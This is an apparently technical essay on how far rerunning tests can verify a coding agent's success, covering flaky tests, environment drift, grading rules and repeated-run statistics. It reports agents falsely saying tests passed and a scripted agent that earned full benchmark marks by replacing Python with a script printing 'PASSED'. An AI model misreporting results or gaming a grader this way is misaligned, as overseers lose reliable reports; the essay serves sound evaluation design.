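# Flaky tests, changing environments and nondeterministic builds: how far re-execution can verify an AI agent's success

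## Checking an agent's work by running it again

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and continues until it judges a software task finished. The usual way to check its result is re-execution, which means running the finished work again, unchanged, to see whether it does what the agent claimed. This tests the claim directly, but it assumes that the same work gives the same outcome each time. Much ordinary software breaks that assumption. Flaky tests can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code, packages and machines can change while the code stays the same, and two builds of the same source code can produce different files.

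### What the agent hands over

Most often the agent submits a patch, a piece of text that lists the lines to remove from a codebase and the lines to add. SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, takes submissions in this form. According to its *Evaluation Guide*, each submission has three fields, for the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch, so it does not include the machine on which the agent worked.

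Other tasks call for a program, as in Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages where the agent mostly writes a solution from scratch in a single file. In daily use, an agent also reports on its work, typically saying that the tests pass. *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (Holloran, 2026) describes five months of running a group of coding agents. Two of them restructured an automated workflow on the same day, and both reported passing tests. Both changes failed the project's own checks within minutes because some unit tests depended on job names that the agents had changed. When asked, one agent said it had read only the end of the test output. Holloran now makes agents paste the test runner's exact summary line, which is harder to get wrong but still describes only one run on one machine.

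In a hypothetical case, a chat server crashes when its settings file doesn't specify a port, and an agent writes a patch that makes the server use a default port. The test for this fix starts the server, waits two seconds and tries to connect. On the agent's machine the server takes 1.4 seconds to start, so the connection succeeds and the agent reports a pass. The patch is correct and remains correct in everything that follows.

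### How a grader reaches a verdict

A grader is everything used to decide whether a submission passes or fails: the tests, the machine, the settings and the rule for combining test results. It runs the tests from a container image, which is a stored copy of the operating system files, packages and code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, explains that each SWE-bench task needs a separate image because the image must contain the repository exactly as it was before the human developers merged their fix.

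Jimenez and colleagues set out the steps, which now take place inside a container:

1. The grader discards any file changes and returns the repository to its state before the human fix.
2. It activates the environment for that version of the project and runs the installation command.
3. It adds the test files that came with the human fix.
4. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not apply, the grader tries to repair its formatting, and a second failure scores zero.
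5. It runs the tests, reads each test's result from the log and compares the results with two lists.

The benchmark's builders made the lists by running each project's tests before and after applying the human fix, which serves as the known solution and is called the reference patch, or often the gold patch. Tests that failed before and passed after went on FAIL_TO_PASS, which is used to check whether a patch solves the problem. Tests that passed both times went on PASS_TO_PASS, which is used to check that the patch breaks nothing else. For the chat server, the connection test belongs on FAIL_TO_PASS, while older tests of logins and message order belong on PASS_TO_PASS. The median SWE-bench task has one test on the first list and 51 on the second.

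The agent sees neither list. Its patch counts as a solution only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the log counts as failed. A single unreliable test on either list can therefore cause a correct patch to be marked as a failure.

The grader needs to start from a clean copy. The first version of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, ran its tests in the same sandbox that the agent had just used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) exploited this with a scripted agent that received full marks without editing any source code, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The revised grader saves the agent's changes as a patch and applies them to a fresh copy of the image, which does not contain the fake Python program.

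### Who relies on the verdict

Leaderboards use pass-or-fail verdicts to rank agents by the share of tasks they resolve. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, the verdict is the reward. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system in which a session may include many model calls, edits and test runs, and the model receives a single number, 1 or 0, at the end.

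Self-improving systems use verdicts to decide what to build next. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It picks the agents to modify next roughly in proportion to their benchmark scores, favoring those with few descendants. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench screened by software engineers, rose from 20% to 50%. A wrong verdict in such a system can change which agents have any descendants.

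Ordinary software teams decide whether to merge an agent's change into their product with the help of continuous integration, a service that automatically runs a project's checks on every proposed change. This service also acts as a grader, but few teams have audited theirs the way benchmark builders have begun to.

### What can change between two runs

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, point out that a verdict depends on the image, the network, the software that selects package versions, and the limits on processor, memory and time, as well as on the patch and the tests. We can sort these factors into the tests, the environment and the build, and the chat server can fail because of any of them.

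The test waits a fixed two seconds for the server to start, which is long enough on a fast machine. If the grader runs a dozen containers at once on a slow one, the server may take anywhere from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds, so the same patch can pass on one run and fail on the next. This is rerun instability, meaning verdicts that differ between runs of the same work in the same environment. The slow machine exposes a weakness in the test, which could be fixed by having the test keep trying to connect for a minute. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* warns that too many parallel workers slow an evaluation down, which makes short waits more likely to run out.

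Environment drift occurs when a change in packages, images, websites or machines alters the verdict on unchanged work. For example, the installation command might fetch the newest release of a networking library, which performs an extra check at startup. The server would then need 2.6 seconds to start on any machine, and the test would fail every time. Rerunning the test on the same day would not reveal the change, because all the runs would agree. Only a comparison with last month's verdict would reveal it.

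Pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version, would have prevented this failure, but it does not make every result reproducible. SWE-bench's maintainers at first expected separate package environments to make grading reproducible, and in April 2024 they added explicit package versions. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) records that results still differed between platforms and users' configurations, and in June the maintainers moved grading into containers. Holloran met a case where the problem was speed, the opposite of the slow chat server. A test passed locally under version 24 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, but failed twice under version 26 because the newer version was fast enough to read a cookie in the same millisecond it expired. In another case, a security check consulted a live database of known vulnerabilities. A change that had passed at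 03:13 failed at 03:20 with no new code, because someone had published a warning in between.

The last source of variation is the build, which turns source code and its listed dependencies into files a machine can run. Suppose an engineer deletes the chat server's image and later rebuilds it from the same instructions, with every package pinned. The old image happened to contain compiled copies of the server's modules, but the new one doesn't, so the server has to compile them when it first starts. This brings the total to 2.3 seconds, and the test fails in every fresh container, although nobody has changed the patch, the test or any package version. Engineers can save storage by deleting images and rebuilding them when needed. The SWE-bench reference puts a full set of images at about 2,000 gigabytes, compared with about 100 for the default setting, which keeps only the shared layers.

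Tests can also pass without covering the production build. One of Holloran's agents wrote an import that worked during development and in the tests, both of which read the source files directly. The import broke in the production build, which moved the files and recalculated their paths.

### Running the work again and running the agent again

"We ran it five times" can mean grading the same patch five times or running the agent five times. Only the first is re-execution. Each new run of the agent produces a new patch, which may solve the problem in another way or not at all. If a second attempt at the chat server produces a patch that prints an error message and exits, that failure is not evidence against the first patch.

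The second kind of repetition is common in benchmark reports. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) selected tasks for an audit by running the company's o3 model 64 times on each problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured a task's difficulty by how many of eight attempts passed. These counts depend on both the agent and the grader. If an agent passes five of eight attempts, the count alone can't show whether it wrote three bad patches or wrote eight good ones, three of which failed because the machine was overloaded.

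Grading the same unchanged work several times can reveal flaky tests. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of training tasks, runs each project's full test suite with and without the reference patch, repeats the procedure three times, and keeps only tasks whose test results stay the same across repetitions. Three matching runs make flakiness less likely but do not rule it out.

### False rejection and false acceptance

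All three failures of the chat server are false rejections, in which correct work fails the test. A false acceptance occurs when incorrect work passes. Suppose another agent's patch lets the server start, but a timing error crashes it on one start in three. That patch will pass a single run of the test two times out of three.

False rejections and false acceptances harm different people. A false rejection takes a point off the agent developer's leaderboard score, and a team either loses a good fix or has an engineer spend hours finding out that nothing was wrong. A false acceptance doesn't hurt the developer at first, but it harms whoever later uses the software and anyone who chose the agent because of its score.

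In training, both errors teach the model something false, and the arithmetic makes a rare error count for a lot. A common method has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt an advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all eight attempts at the chat server are correct and pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If one of them fails because of the slow machine, the average reward falls to 0.875 and the failed attempt is roughly two and a half standard deviations below it, so training pushes the model strongly away from a correct patch.

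Developers of training systems know about this problem and exclude the failures they can recognise. *SWE-Master* (2026) leaves out attempts whose container did not start, and Du and colleagues give zero weight to attempts spoiled by an infrastructure failure. Neither rule would obviously exclude the chat server's failure, because its container starts, its tests run, and one of them fails just as it would on a bad patch. SWE-bench's guide has a separate count for failures that either the environment or the patch could have caused, but these remain in the total of unsuccessful submissions.

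### A repeatable verdict can still be wrong

Re-execution doesn't detect when a test requires too much or too little, because such a test can give the same wrong verdict on every run. Suppose someone repairs the chat server's test so that it keeps trying to connect instead of waiting two seconds, and the verdict no longer depends on the machine's speed. The test still checks that the server's log contains the words "using fallback port", which appear in the reference patch but not in the bug report. An agent that fixes the bug but logs "no port set, using default" will fail every time. A weaker test that checks only whether the port opens will always pass a server that answers every message with an error.

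Real benchmarks contain both tests that reject valid solutions and tests that accept faulty ones. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail at the import, however often the grader runs them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, mostly by faults that similarly recur on every run. Weak tests also distort scores. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that when researchers strengthened the tests behind the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

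Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed figures, from an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Two language models looked for suspect tests and patches, and the researchers counted an error only when running code reproduced it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected some correct fix. Of 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on tasks that survived the audit, 26% were wrong. Models trained on 512 audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, and 2.7 higher on SWE-Bench Pro, than models trained on 512 unaudited tasks of matched difficulty. Adding tests to catch wrong patches did not detectably change these scores, but the new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches, so the experiment doesn't show how the rest affect a model.

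Benchmark builders commonly check a grader by confirming that the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails. This is useful, but it tests only one correct solution and one wrong one. Dan and colleagues call a task valid only if all correct solutions pass and all others fail. Applying that standard, they repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, leaving 642 in the benchmark. In 16 of the removed tasks, FAIL_TO_PASS listed a whole test file instead of particular tests, so an unrelated flaky test could make a correct patch fail.

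## What probability theory says about repeated runs

Rerunning a flaky test can correct a wrong verdict or produce one, depending on how the grader combines the results. The simplest model assumes that runs are independent and that each run passes with probability p if the work is correct and q if it is wrong. With a single run, the chance of a false rejection is 1 − p and the chance of a false acceptance is q.

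### Any pass, all passes or a majority

The any-pass rule accepts work if at least one of n runs passes. Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, describe it as the most common way of coping with flaky tests: developers rerun a failed test several times and count a single pass as success. The all-pass rule accepts work only if every run passes, and the majority rule accepts it if more than half do. For correct work, the chances of acceptance are:

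- any-pass: 1 − (1 − p)^n
- all-pass: p^n
- majority: the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of [n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The term in square brackets counts the orders in which k passes can fall among n runs. Replacing p with q gives the probabilities for wrong work.

Suppose p = 0.95, q = 0.2 and the grader makes five runs. Any-pass accepts wrong work with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. All-pass rejects correct work with probability 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The last column of the table assumes that 30% of submissions are correct.

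| Rule | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Share of accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 20% | 67% |
| Any-pass, five runs | over 99.9% | 67% | 39% |
| All-pass, five runs | 77% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| Majority of five | 99.9% | 5.8% | 88% |

Under any-pass, most of the accepted work in this example is wrong. Gruber and colleagues warn that reruns can also hide real bugs in ordinary testing, because a flaky failure sometimes comes from the program rather than the test.

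The majority rule does well here because p is above one half and q is below it. The chat-server patch that crashes on one start in three has q = 2/3. A majority of five runs accepts that patch 79% of the time, compared with 67% for a single run, and more runs push the acceptance rate towards 100%. The all-pass rule accepts it in 13% of sets of five runs.

### How small failure rates add up

A grader's p depends on every test in the suite. If each of 1,000 independent tests fails spuriously once in 1,000 runs, the chance that they all pass is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so 63% of suite runs contain at least one false failure. At the same failure rate, a SWE-bench task with the median numbers of tests, one FAIL_TO_PASS and 51 PASS_TO_PASS, would have a p of about 0.95.

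Rerunning only the failed tests rejects far fewer correct patches than rerunning the whole suite. With 1,000 tests that each fail spuriously 0.1% of the time, five full runs would all contain a spurious failure 10% of the time. If the grader instead retries each failed test once, it rejects a correct patch only when some test fails twice, which happens about 0.1% of the time. However, the retry also lets more bugs through. A bug that one test catches on 80% of runs gets through 36% of the time with a retry, compared with 20% without.

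### What a clean record proves

If work fails in a fraction r of its runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − r)^n. A 95% chance requires at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − r) runs, which is 299 when r is 1%. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to the tests of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, and calculates that even 1,000 reruns have less than a 10% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. The failure rate is usually an estimate, and if the true rate is lower, more runs are needed. One failure in 10,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 56,000, so a cautious tester would need some 169,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

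False rejections take far fewer runs to question than false acceptances. If correct work passes 95% of its runs, one rerun after a failure has a 95% chance of passing. A tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure from a buggy patch that passes at the same rate.

The same formula, solved for r, gives an upper limit on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure:

upper limit at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

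Three clean runs, the number that SWE-rebench V2 requires, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. At any higher rate, three clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The limit falls to 45% after five clean runs, 4.95% after 59 and 2.98% after 99. Above about 30 runs, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation of the limit, where n is the number of runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut for medical trials but warns that observing no harm doesn't show a treatment to be harmless.

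Ding and colleagues used the limit after regrading 59 accepted patches with the grader's network access switched off. All 59 still passed, so the rejection rate could still be as high as 4.95%. Bringing the limit below 3% would have taken 99 patches without a rejection. But the 59 patches came from only 25 tasks, and patches for the same task share tests and an image, so they may fail together. Treating the tasks as the independent units gives a limit of 11.29% on the share of tasks with a rejection, not the share of patches.

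### Choosing when to stop

A grader can also decide how many runs to make as the results come in. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test tracks the probability of the results so far if the work is correct, divided by their probability if it is wrong. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.2, each pass multiplies this ratio by 0.95 ÷ 0.2 = 4.75, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05 ÷ 0.8 = 1/16. To keep both kinds of error at about 1%, the grader accepts the work when the ratio reaches 99, rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/99, and otherwise makes another run.

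Three passes in a row bring the ratio to 107, so the grader accepts. Two failures in a row bring it to 1/256, so the grader rejects. Across all possible sequences, this procedure accepts 0.9% of wrong work, compared with 5.8% for a majority of five, and rejects less than 0.4% of correct work. It averages 3.5 runs for correct work and three for wrong work. Any-pass performs so badly in this example because it accepts work after one failure and one pass, when the ratio is 0.3 and the results favour the work being wrong by more than three to one.

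*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applied Wald's sequential test to repeated runs of the agents themselves, where each trial costs money. The system returns "inconclusive" when there is too little evidence for a pass or a fail. Sequential testing reduced the number of trials by 78%.

Wald's test fixes its thresholds before the first run. A party that can instead rerun the work, stop when it likes and report only the last result can get wrong work to pass. With q = 0.2, wrong work takes five runs on average to pass, and it has a 96% chance of passing at least once in 14 runs. Even wrong work that passes only 1% of its runs has a 95% chance of passing at least once in 299 runs. An agent told to continue until the tests pass is in effect using the any-pass rule with no limit on n.

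Reporting every run doesn't solve the problem if the party still chooses when to stop. Suppose the party reports all results but stops as soon as passes outnumber failures. Let x be the chance that this ever happens for wrong work. Either the first run passes, with probability q, or it fails and passes must then gain two on failures, which has probability x². So x = q + (1 − q)x². When q is below one half, the solution is x = q ÷ (1 − q). For q = 0.2 this is 25%, more than four times the error rate of a majority vote over a fixed five runs.

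Statisticians call this optional stopping. Wald's test remains valid under it because, if the work is wrong, the likelihood ratio has at most a 1-in-99 chance of ever reaching 99, however long the runs continue. A grader that uses a simple majority has to set the number of runs beforehand and count all of them.

### When reruns repeat the same error

These calculations assume independent runs, but reruns often share a machine, an image or an outage. Suppose p is 0.95 only because a package server is down 5% of the time. Five runs within the same minute will all pass or all fail, so any-pass still rejects 5% of correct work. If the runs were independent, it would reject about three correct submissions in ten million.

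Kim and colleagues list less obvious sources of dependence between runs, including warm file caches, changes in processor speed and competition from other jobs. Failures may then cluster, with long clean stretches between them, so a calculation that assumes independence can recommend too few runs. Gruber and colleagues had noticed whole batches of runs failing on one machine, so they split 200 runs into ten blocks and ran the blocks on different machines, several hours apart.

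Partial dependence between runs also removes much of the benefit of repeating them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) models repeated checks by giving each candidate its own chance of passing, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over the values from 0 to 1. Checks of the same candidate are independent once its chance is set. If we apply this model to the running example, with average pass rates of 0.95 for correct work and 0.2 for wrong work and a correlation of 0.5 between runs, a majority of five accepts 18% of wrong work and rejects 4% of correct work, compared with 20% and 5% for a single run. For estimating an average pass rate, n runs with correlation r between each pair are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent runs. At r = 0.5, five runs are worth 1.7 independent runs, and no number of runs is worth more than two.

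An average can also hide errors that recur on every run, which *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) calls persistent. If 20% of wrong programs always pass and the rest always fail, the average q is 0.2, but the any-pass, all-pass and majority rules all accept 20% of wrong programs, no matter how many runs there are.

More checks can make accepted work less reliable. Iyengar shows that, with an unlimited supply of candidates, majority voting has this effect if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. The evidence comes from eight language models acting as judges, which differ from tests but can share errors in the same way. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, replacing one judgement with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase than for correct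 answers, which rose from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The share of problems solved barely changed, so the extra judgements were mostly wasted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine judgements reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share solved by up to 4.8 percentage points.

A rerun is therefore more informative when it changes something that might have caused the error, such as the machine, the day or the image. Ding and colleagues found 23 cases in which six reruns on one machine all contradicted an archived verdict. In seven of those cases, the disagreement did not recur on a second machine.

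### Picking the best of many attempts

Many systems run an agent repeatedly and submit an attempt that passes. This has the same weakness as optional stopping, except that the system generates new attempts instead of rerunning the tests on the same one. If every attempt is wrong and each independently passes with probability q = 0.2, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 99%.

Selecting by numerical score also favours lucky candidates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) models a candidate's true quality and its score as normally distributed with correlation ρ. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate then gains only ρ times as much quality as choosing with a score that measured quality perfectly. With 100 candidates and ρ = 0.5, the winner's score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 above.

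Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false acceptances cap what repeated attempts can gain, however large the budget. Let c be the share of attempts that are correct. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability cp, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − c)q, so s = cp + (1 − c)q is the chance that the grader accepts an attempt at all. Iyengar's later formula gives the chance of submitting a correct attempt after N tries:

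success = (cp ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the grader accepts at least one attempt, which rises towards 1 as N grows. With c = 0.3, p = 0.95 and q = 0.2, success rises from 28.5% with one attempt to 63% with five, but it never exceeds 67%, even though the chance that at least one attempt is correct approaches 100%.

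Stroebl and colleagues tested the cap on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the grader and much larger test suites to decide which solutions were correct. Passing solutions from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Several weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because a single GPT-4o attempt was more likely to be correct than one of their passing solutions.

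Long searches are riskier when tasks differ in difficulty, because the tasks that remain unsolved tend to be the hard ones. For a small Llama model, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The grader accepted every correct attempt and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these figures, one rejection raises the chance that a task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. From the third attempt on, an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong than right. If the loss from a false acceptance equals the gain from a correct solution, it is best to stop after two attempts, even when computing is free. In the experiment itself, when the loss was four times the gain, five attempts or fewer were best for all four models. When the loss was smaller relative to the gain, the best number varied widely between models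 and was much higher for some.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) later stated the same cap for unlimited resampling. Iyengar adds that with few attempts the cap matters little and false rejections can do more damage. When an agent had only one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task, screening its patches with a language model lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct patches and there were no others to use instead. The best policy was no screening for one attempt, lenient screening for two and stricter screening for four or more.

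A strong model's wrong solutions can pass tests more often than a weak model's and still make up a smaller share of the solutions that pass. In one of Iyengar's results, the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, but it measures the share of wrong solutions that pass, whereas the cap depends on the share of passing solutions that are wrong. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then 12% of the weak model's passing solutions would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

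Re-execution can raise the cap if the false acceptances vary from run to run. In the example with a cap of 67%, requiring each attempt to pass three independent runs reduces q from 0.2 to 0.008 and p from 0.95 to 0.86, which raises the cap to 98%. If the same 20% of wrong attempts pass every time, the cap falls slightly, to 65%, because the extra runs reject some correct attempts but none of the wrong ones that passed the first run.

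## Experiments that rerun tests on unchanged code

To measure how often tests are flaky, researchers keep a project's code fixed, run its tests many times and count the tests that pass in some runs and fail in others. They can also vary one condition at a time. Running the tests in the same order exposes failures that come from timing or chance. Shuffling the order exposes tests that interfere with each other, and restricting the processor or memory exposes tests that need a fast machine.

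An experiment's set-up determines which flaky tests it can find. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) counted crashes and timeouts as failures, ignored skipped tests, and ran each C++ test in its own container with a fixed share of the machine's resources. This isolation kept the tests from disturbing one another, so the experiment could find little except flakiness that arises inside a single test.

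### Why tests are flaky

The usual classification of the causes of flaky tests comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014). Luo, Hariri and colleagues studied past fixes instead of rerunning tests. They searched the change history of the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects for "intermit" and "flak", read the 1,129 matching changes, and studied 201 likely fixes of flaky tests in detail. They could identify the cause for 161 of them.

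Nearly half of the 161 were asynchronous waits, in which a test starts work in the background and checks the result before it is ready. The chat server's two-second wait is one of these, and Luo and colleagues describe an almost identical test in HBase, a database. That test slept for two seconds while a server started and failed whenever the server took longer. The developers replaced the sleep with a call that waits until the server responds, and set the whole test to fail if it ran longer than 180 seconds.

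Another 32 involved races between threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Suppose two threads each add one to a counter at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both write 6 and one addition is lost. A test that checks for 7 fails only when the threads happen to overlap this way.

Gruber and colleagues found examples of several other causes in Python projects:

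- **Network:** a test of a mapping library queries an online service and fails if the answer takes more than ten seconds.
- **Time:** a test of a scheduling library creates a job that runs every five minutes and checks that the next run is at least a second away. That is false for one second in every 300.
- **Randomness:** a test of a card-game library shuffles a deck and checks that the top card has changed. A fair shuffle of 52 cards leaves the same card on top once in 52 times.
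- **Unordered collections:** a test compares a list in a fixed order with items that can arrive in any order, such as the files in a folder. Python's sets have behaved this way since version 3.3, when the language began to randomise the function that determines their internal order.

The table compares the causes of flakiness in the Apache repairs with those in 100 flaky Python tests that Gruber and colleagues classified by hand. Their sample excludes order-dependent tests.

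| Cause | Apache repairs (of 161) | Python tests (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous wait | 74 | 3 |
| Races between threads | 32 | 3 |
| Test order | 19 | not sampled |
| Resource leak | 11 | 2 |
| Network | 10 | 42 |
| Time | 5 | 4 |
| Reading and writing files | 4 | 7 |
| Randomness | 4 | 37 |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 3 | 0 |
| Unordered collections | 1 | 1 |
| Test time limit too short | no such category | 1 |

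The Apache repairs came largely from server software such as HBase and Hadoop, and included only failures that developers had noticed and thought worth fixing. The Python tests came from a wide range of published packages, half of which had three tests or fewer. The proportions found in either set may not hold for other projects.

### An order-dependent test, step by step

A test suite should give the same results whatever order its tests run in. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined this assumption in *Empirically revisiting the test independence assumption*. Suppose all the chat server's tests run in one process and share a settings object, where the default port is 8000.

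1. Test A changes the port to 9000, starts the server, confirms that it listens on 9000, and ends without changing the setting back.
2. Test B starts the server without choosing a port and checks that it listens on 8000.
3. If B runs before A, both tests pass every time.
4. If A runs before B, the server in test B listens on port 9000, so B fails every time.
5. If B runs alone, it passes.

Gruber and colleagues ran each project's tests 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in random orders. Given a test B that fails whenever test A runs before it, a fixed order that puts B before A lets B pass all 200 runs. In the shuffled runs, A comes before B about half the time, so B fails about 100 times. The researchers classed such a test as order-dependent and then ran it alone. Because B passes alone, they would call it a victim and A its polluter. A test that always fails alone is brittle, meaning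 it needs another test to run first and prepare something, such as a database connection. Of 4,461 order-dependent tests, 3,168 were victims and 738 were brittle, and the researchers could not analyse the rest.

The fix is to have test A restore the port when it finishes. Luo and colleagues found that 74% of fixes for order-dependent tests cleaned up shared state this way.

If a grader always runs the tests in the same order, B's result will never change. But if an agent adds a test file, or the grader starts splitting the tests among parallel workers, A may start running before B. A correct patch would then fail on every run, and rerunning the tests in the new order would not show why.

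A test can also leave behind state that affects its own next run. Berndt and colleagues found 13 flaky tests in the existing test suite of MySQL, a database, and all 13 did this. One counted events in variables that kept their values between runs, so it passed the first time and failed on later runs. A grader that repeats a test without restarting the process can therefore cause the test to fail.

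### How common flaky tests are

Gruber and colleagues ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 Python projects and found 7,571 flaky ones, or 0.86%. The flaky tests came from 1,006 projects, 4.5% of the total. Projects labelled as stable contained flaky tests more often than early prototypes did, probably because they had more tests.

Order dependence accounted for 59% of the flaky tests. Another 28% failed because of the test infrastructure, for example when the package installer could not fetch a dependency or the disk was full. The researchers had spread ten blocks of runs over different machines and hours, and they attributed a test's flakiness to the infrastructure if its result differed between blocks but never within one. The remaining 952 tests, or 0.11% of all those examined, were unstable in a fixed order for reasons within the project.

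Lam, Oei and colleagues (2019) built *iDFlakies* to find order-dependent tests in Java projects by running the tests in 20 to 60 different orders. When a test fails, the tool repeats that order up to twice, which helps to separate failures caused by the order from those with other causes. By Gruber and colleagues' count, the tool found that 0.47% of 89,568 tests were flaky, half of them because of order. It found flaky tests in 12% of the projects, but that figure is inflated because earlier researchers had picked 26 of the 683 projects specifically because they contained flaky tests.

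FlakeFlagger, a study of 24 Java projects by Alshammari and colleagues, had the most runs per project. They ran each project's tests 10,000 times, deleting temporary files and rebooting the machine after every run, which took more than five years of computing time. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting data set contains 21,661 tests, of which 802 (3.7%) were flaky. This share is higher partly because of the extra runs, but the projects also came from earlier research on flaky tests, so the figure does not show how common such tests are in Java generally.

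Gruber and colleagues used each flaky test's pass rate to calculate how many runs it takes to expose one. A tester needs about 170 runs to be 95% sure that a test is not flaky for reasons unrelated to test order, and 31 shuffled runs to rule out order dependence with the same confidence. Ten runs reveal on average no more than a third of the tests whose flakiness is unrelated to order and 54% of the order-dependent tests, so the three repetitions behind SWE-rebench V2 would miss most tests of either kind. Even after 200 fixed-order runs, the researchers could be confident only that they had found at least 61% of the tests that are flaky for reasons other than order.

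After a flaky test fails, one rerun is usually enough for a 95% chance of seeing it pass, or three if the result depends on test order. These figures exclude infrastructure failures.

### Processor and memory limits

In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) ran the tests of 52 Java, JavaScript and Python projects 300 times in each of 16 settings. One setting gave the tests four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. The others cut the processor to a tenth of a core, cut the memory to half a gigabyte, slowed the disk or network, or combined some of these limits. A second round used 12 settings typical of rented cloud machines.

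With no resource restrictions, 86 tests were flaky. Across all settings the number rose to 608, partly because the restricted settings had at least fifteen times as many runs. A fairer measure of the restrictions' effect is that 283 of the 608 tests (46.5%) had failure rates that changed by more than chance would explain when resources were short.

One of these tests runs a short piece of JavaScript inside a sandbox that stops any script using too much processor time or memory. With no change to the code, it failed falsely in 2 of 300 unrestricted runs (under 1%), 18 of 300 when limited to half a gigabyte of memory, and 80 of 300 when limited to a tenth of a processor core (27%). Most affected tests changed less, but Silva and colleagues think these milder cases may be more dangerous because developers are less likely to suspect the machine.

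Limiting the processor alone affected about 110 tests. Limiting memory affected 64, but 52 of those belonged to one Python project, setuptools. Slow disks and networks mattered much less.

Giving a test more computing resources does not always make it less flaky. One test in a Java networking library closes a connection and then checks that the connection is in the process of closing. On an overloaded machine the connection may still be open, and on an idle one it may have closed already. The test failed 14 times in 300 runs without resource limits, as few as four times with moderate limits, and up to 69 times with severe ones. Two tests in the Timely project were flaky in every setting because they use random numbers seeded from the clock, which don't depend on the machine's resources.

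Silva and colleagues reported the problem to 14 projects. Six replied, and four of them made changes. The other two preferred to fix the tests rather than tell people what machine to use. That is the better remedy where it is possible, since the next person to run the tests may use a different machine. But a grader's operator often can't change the tests, and the best setting differed from project to project.

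### Tests that fail together

In the previous section's calculation of how small failure rates add up, each test failed independently. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Systemic Flakiness*, using the 10,000 runs from FlakeFlagger. For each pair of flaky tests in a project, they compared the sets of runs in which the two tests failed:

distance = 1 − (runs in which both failed ÷ runs in which at least one failed)

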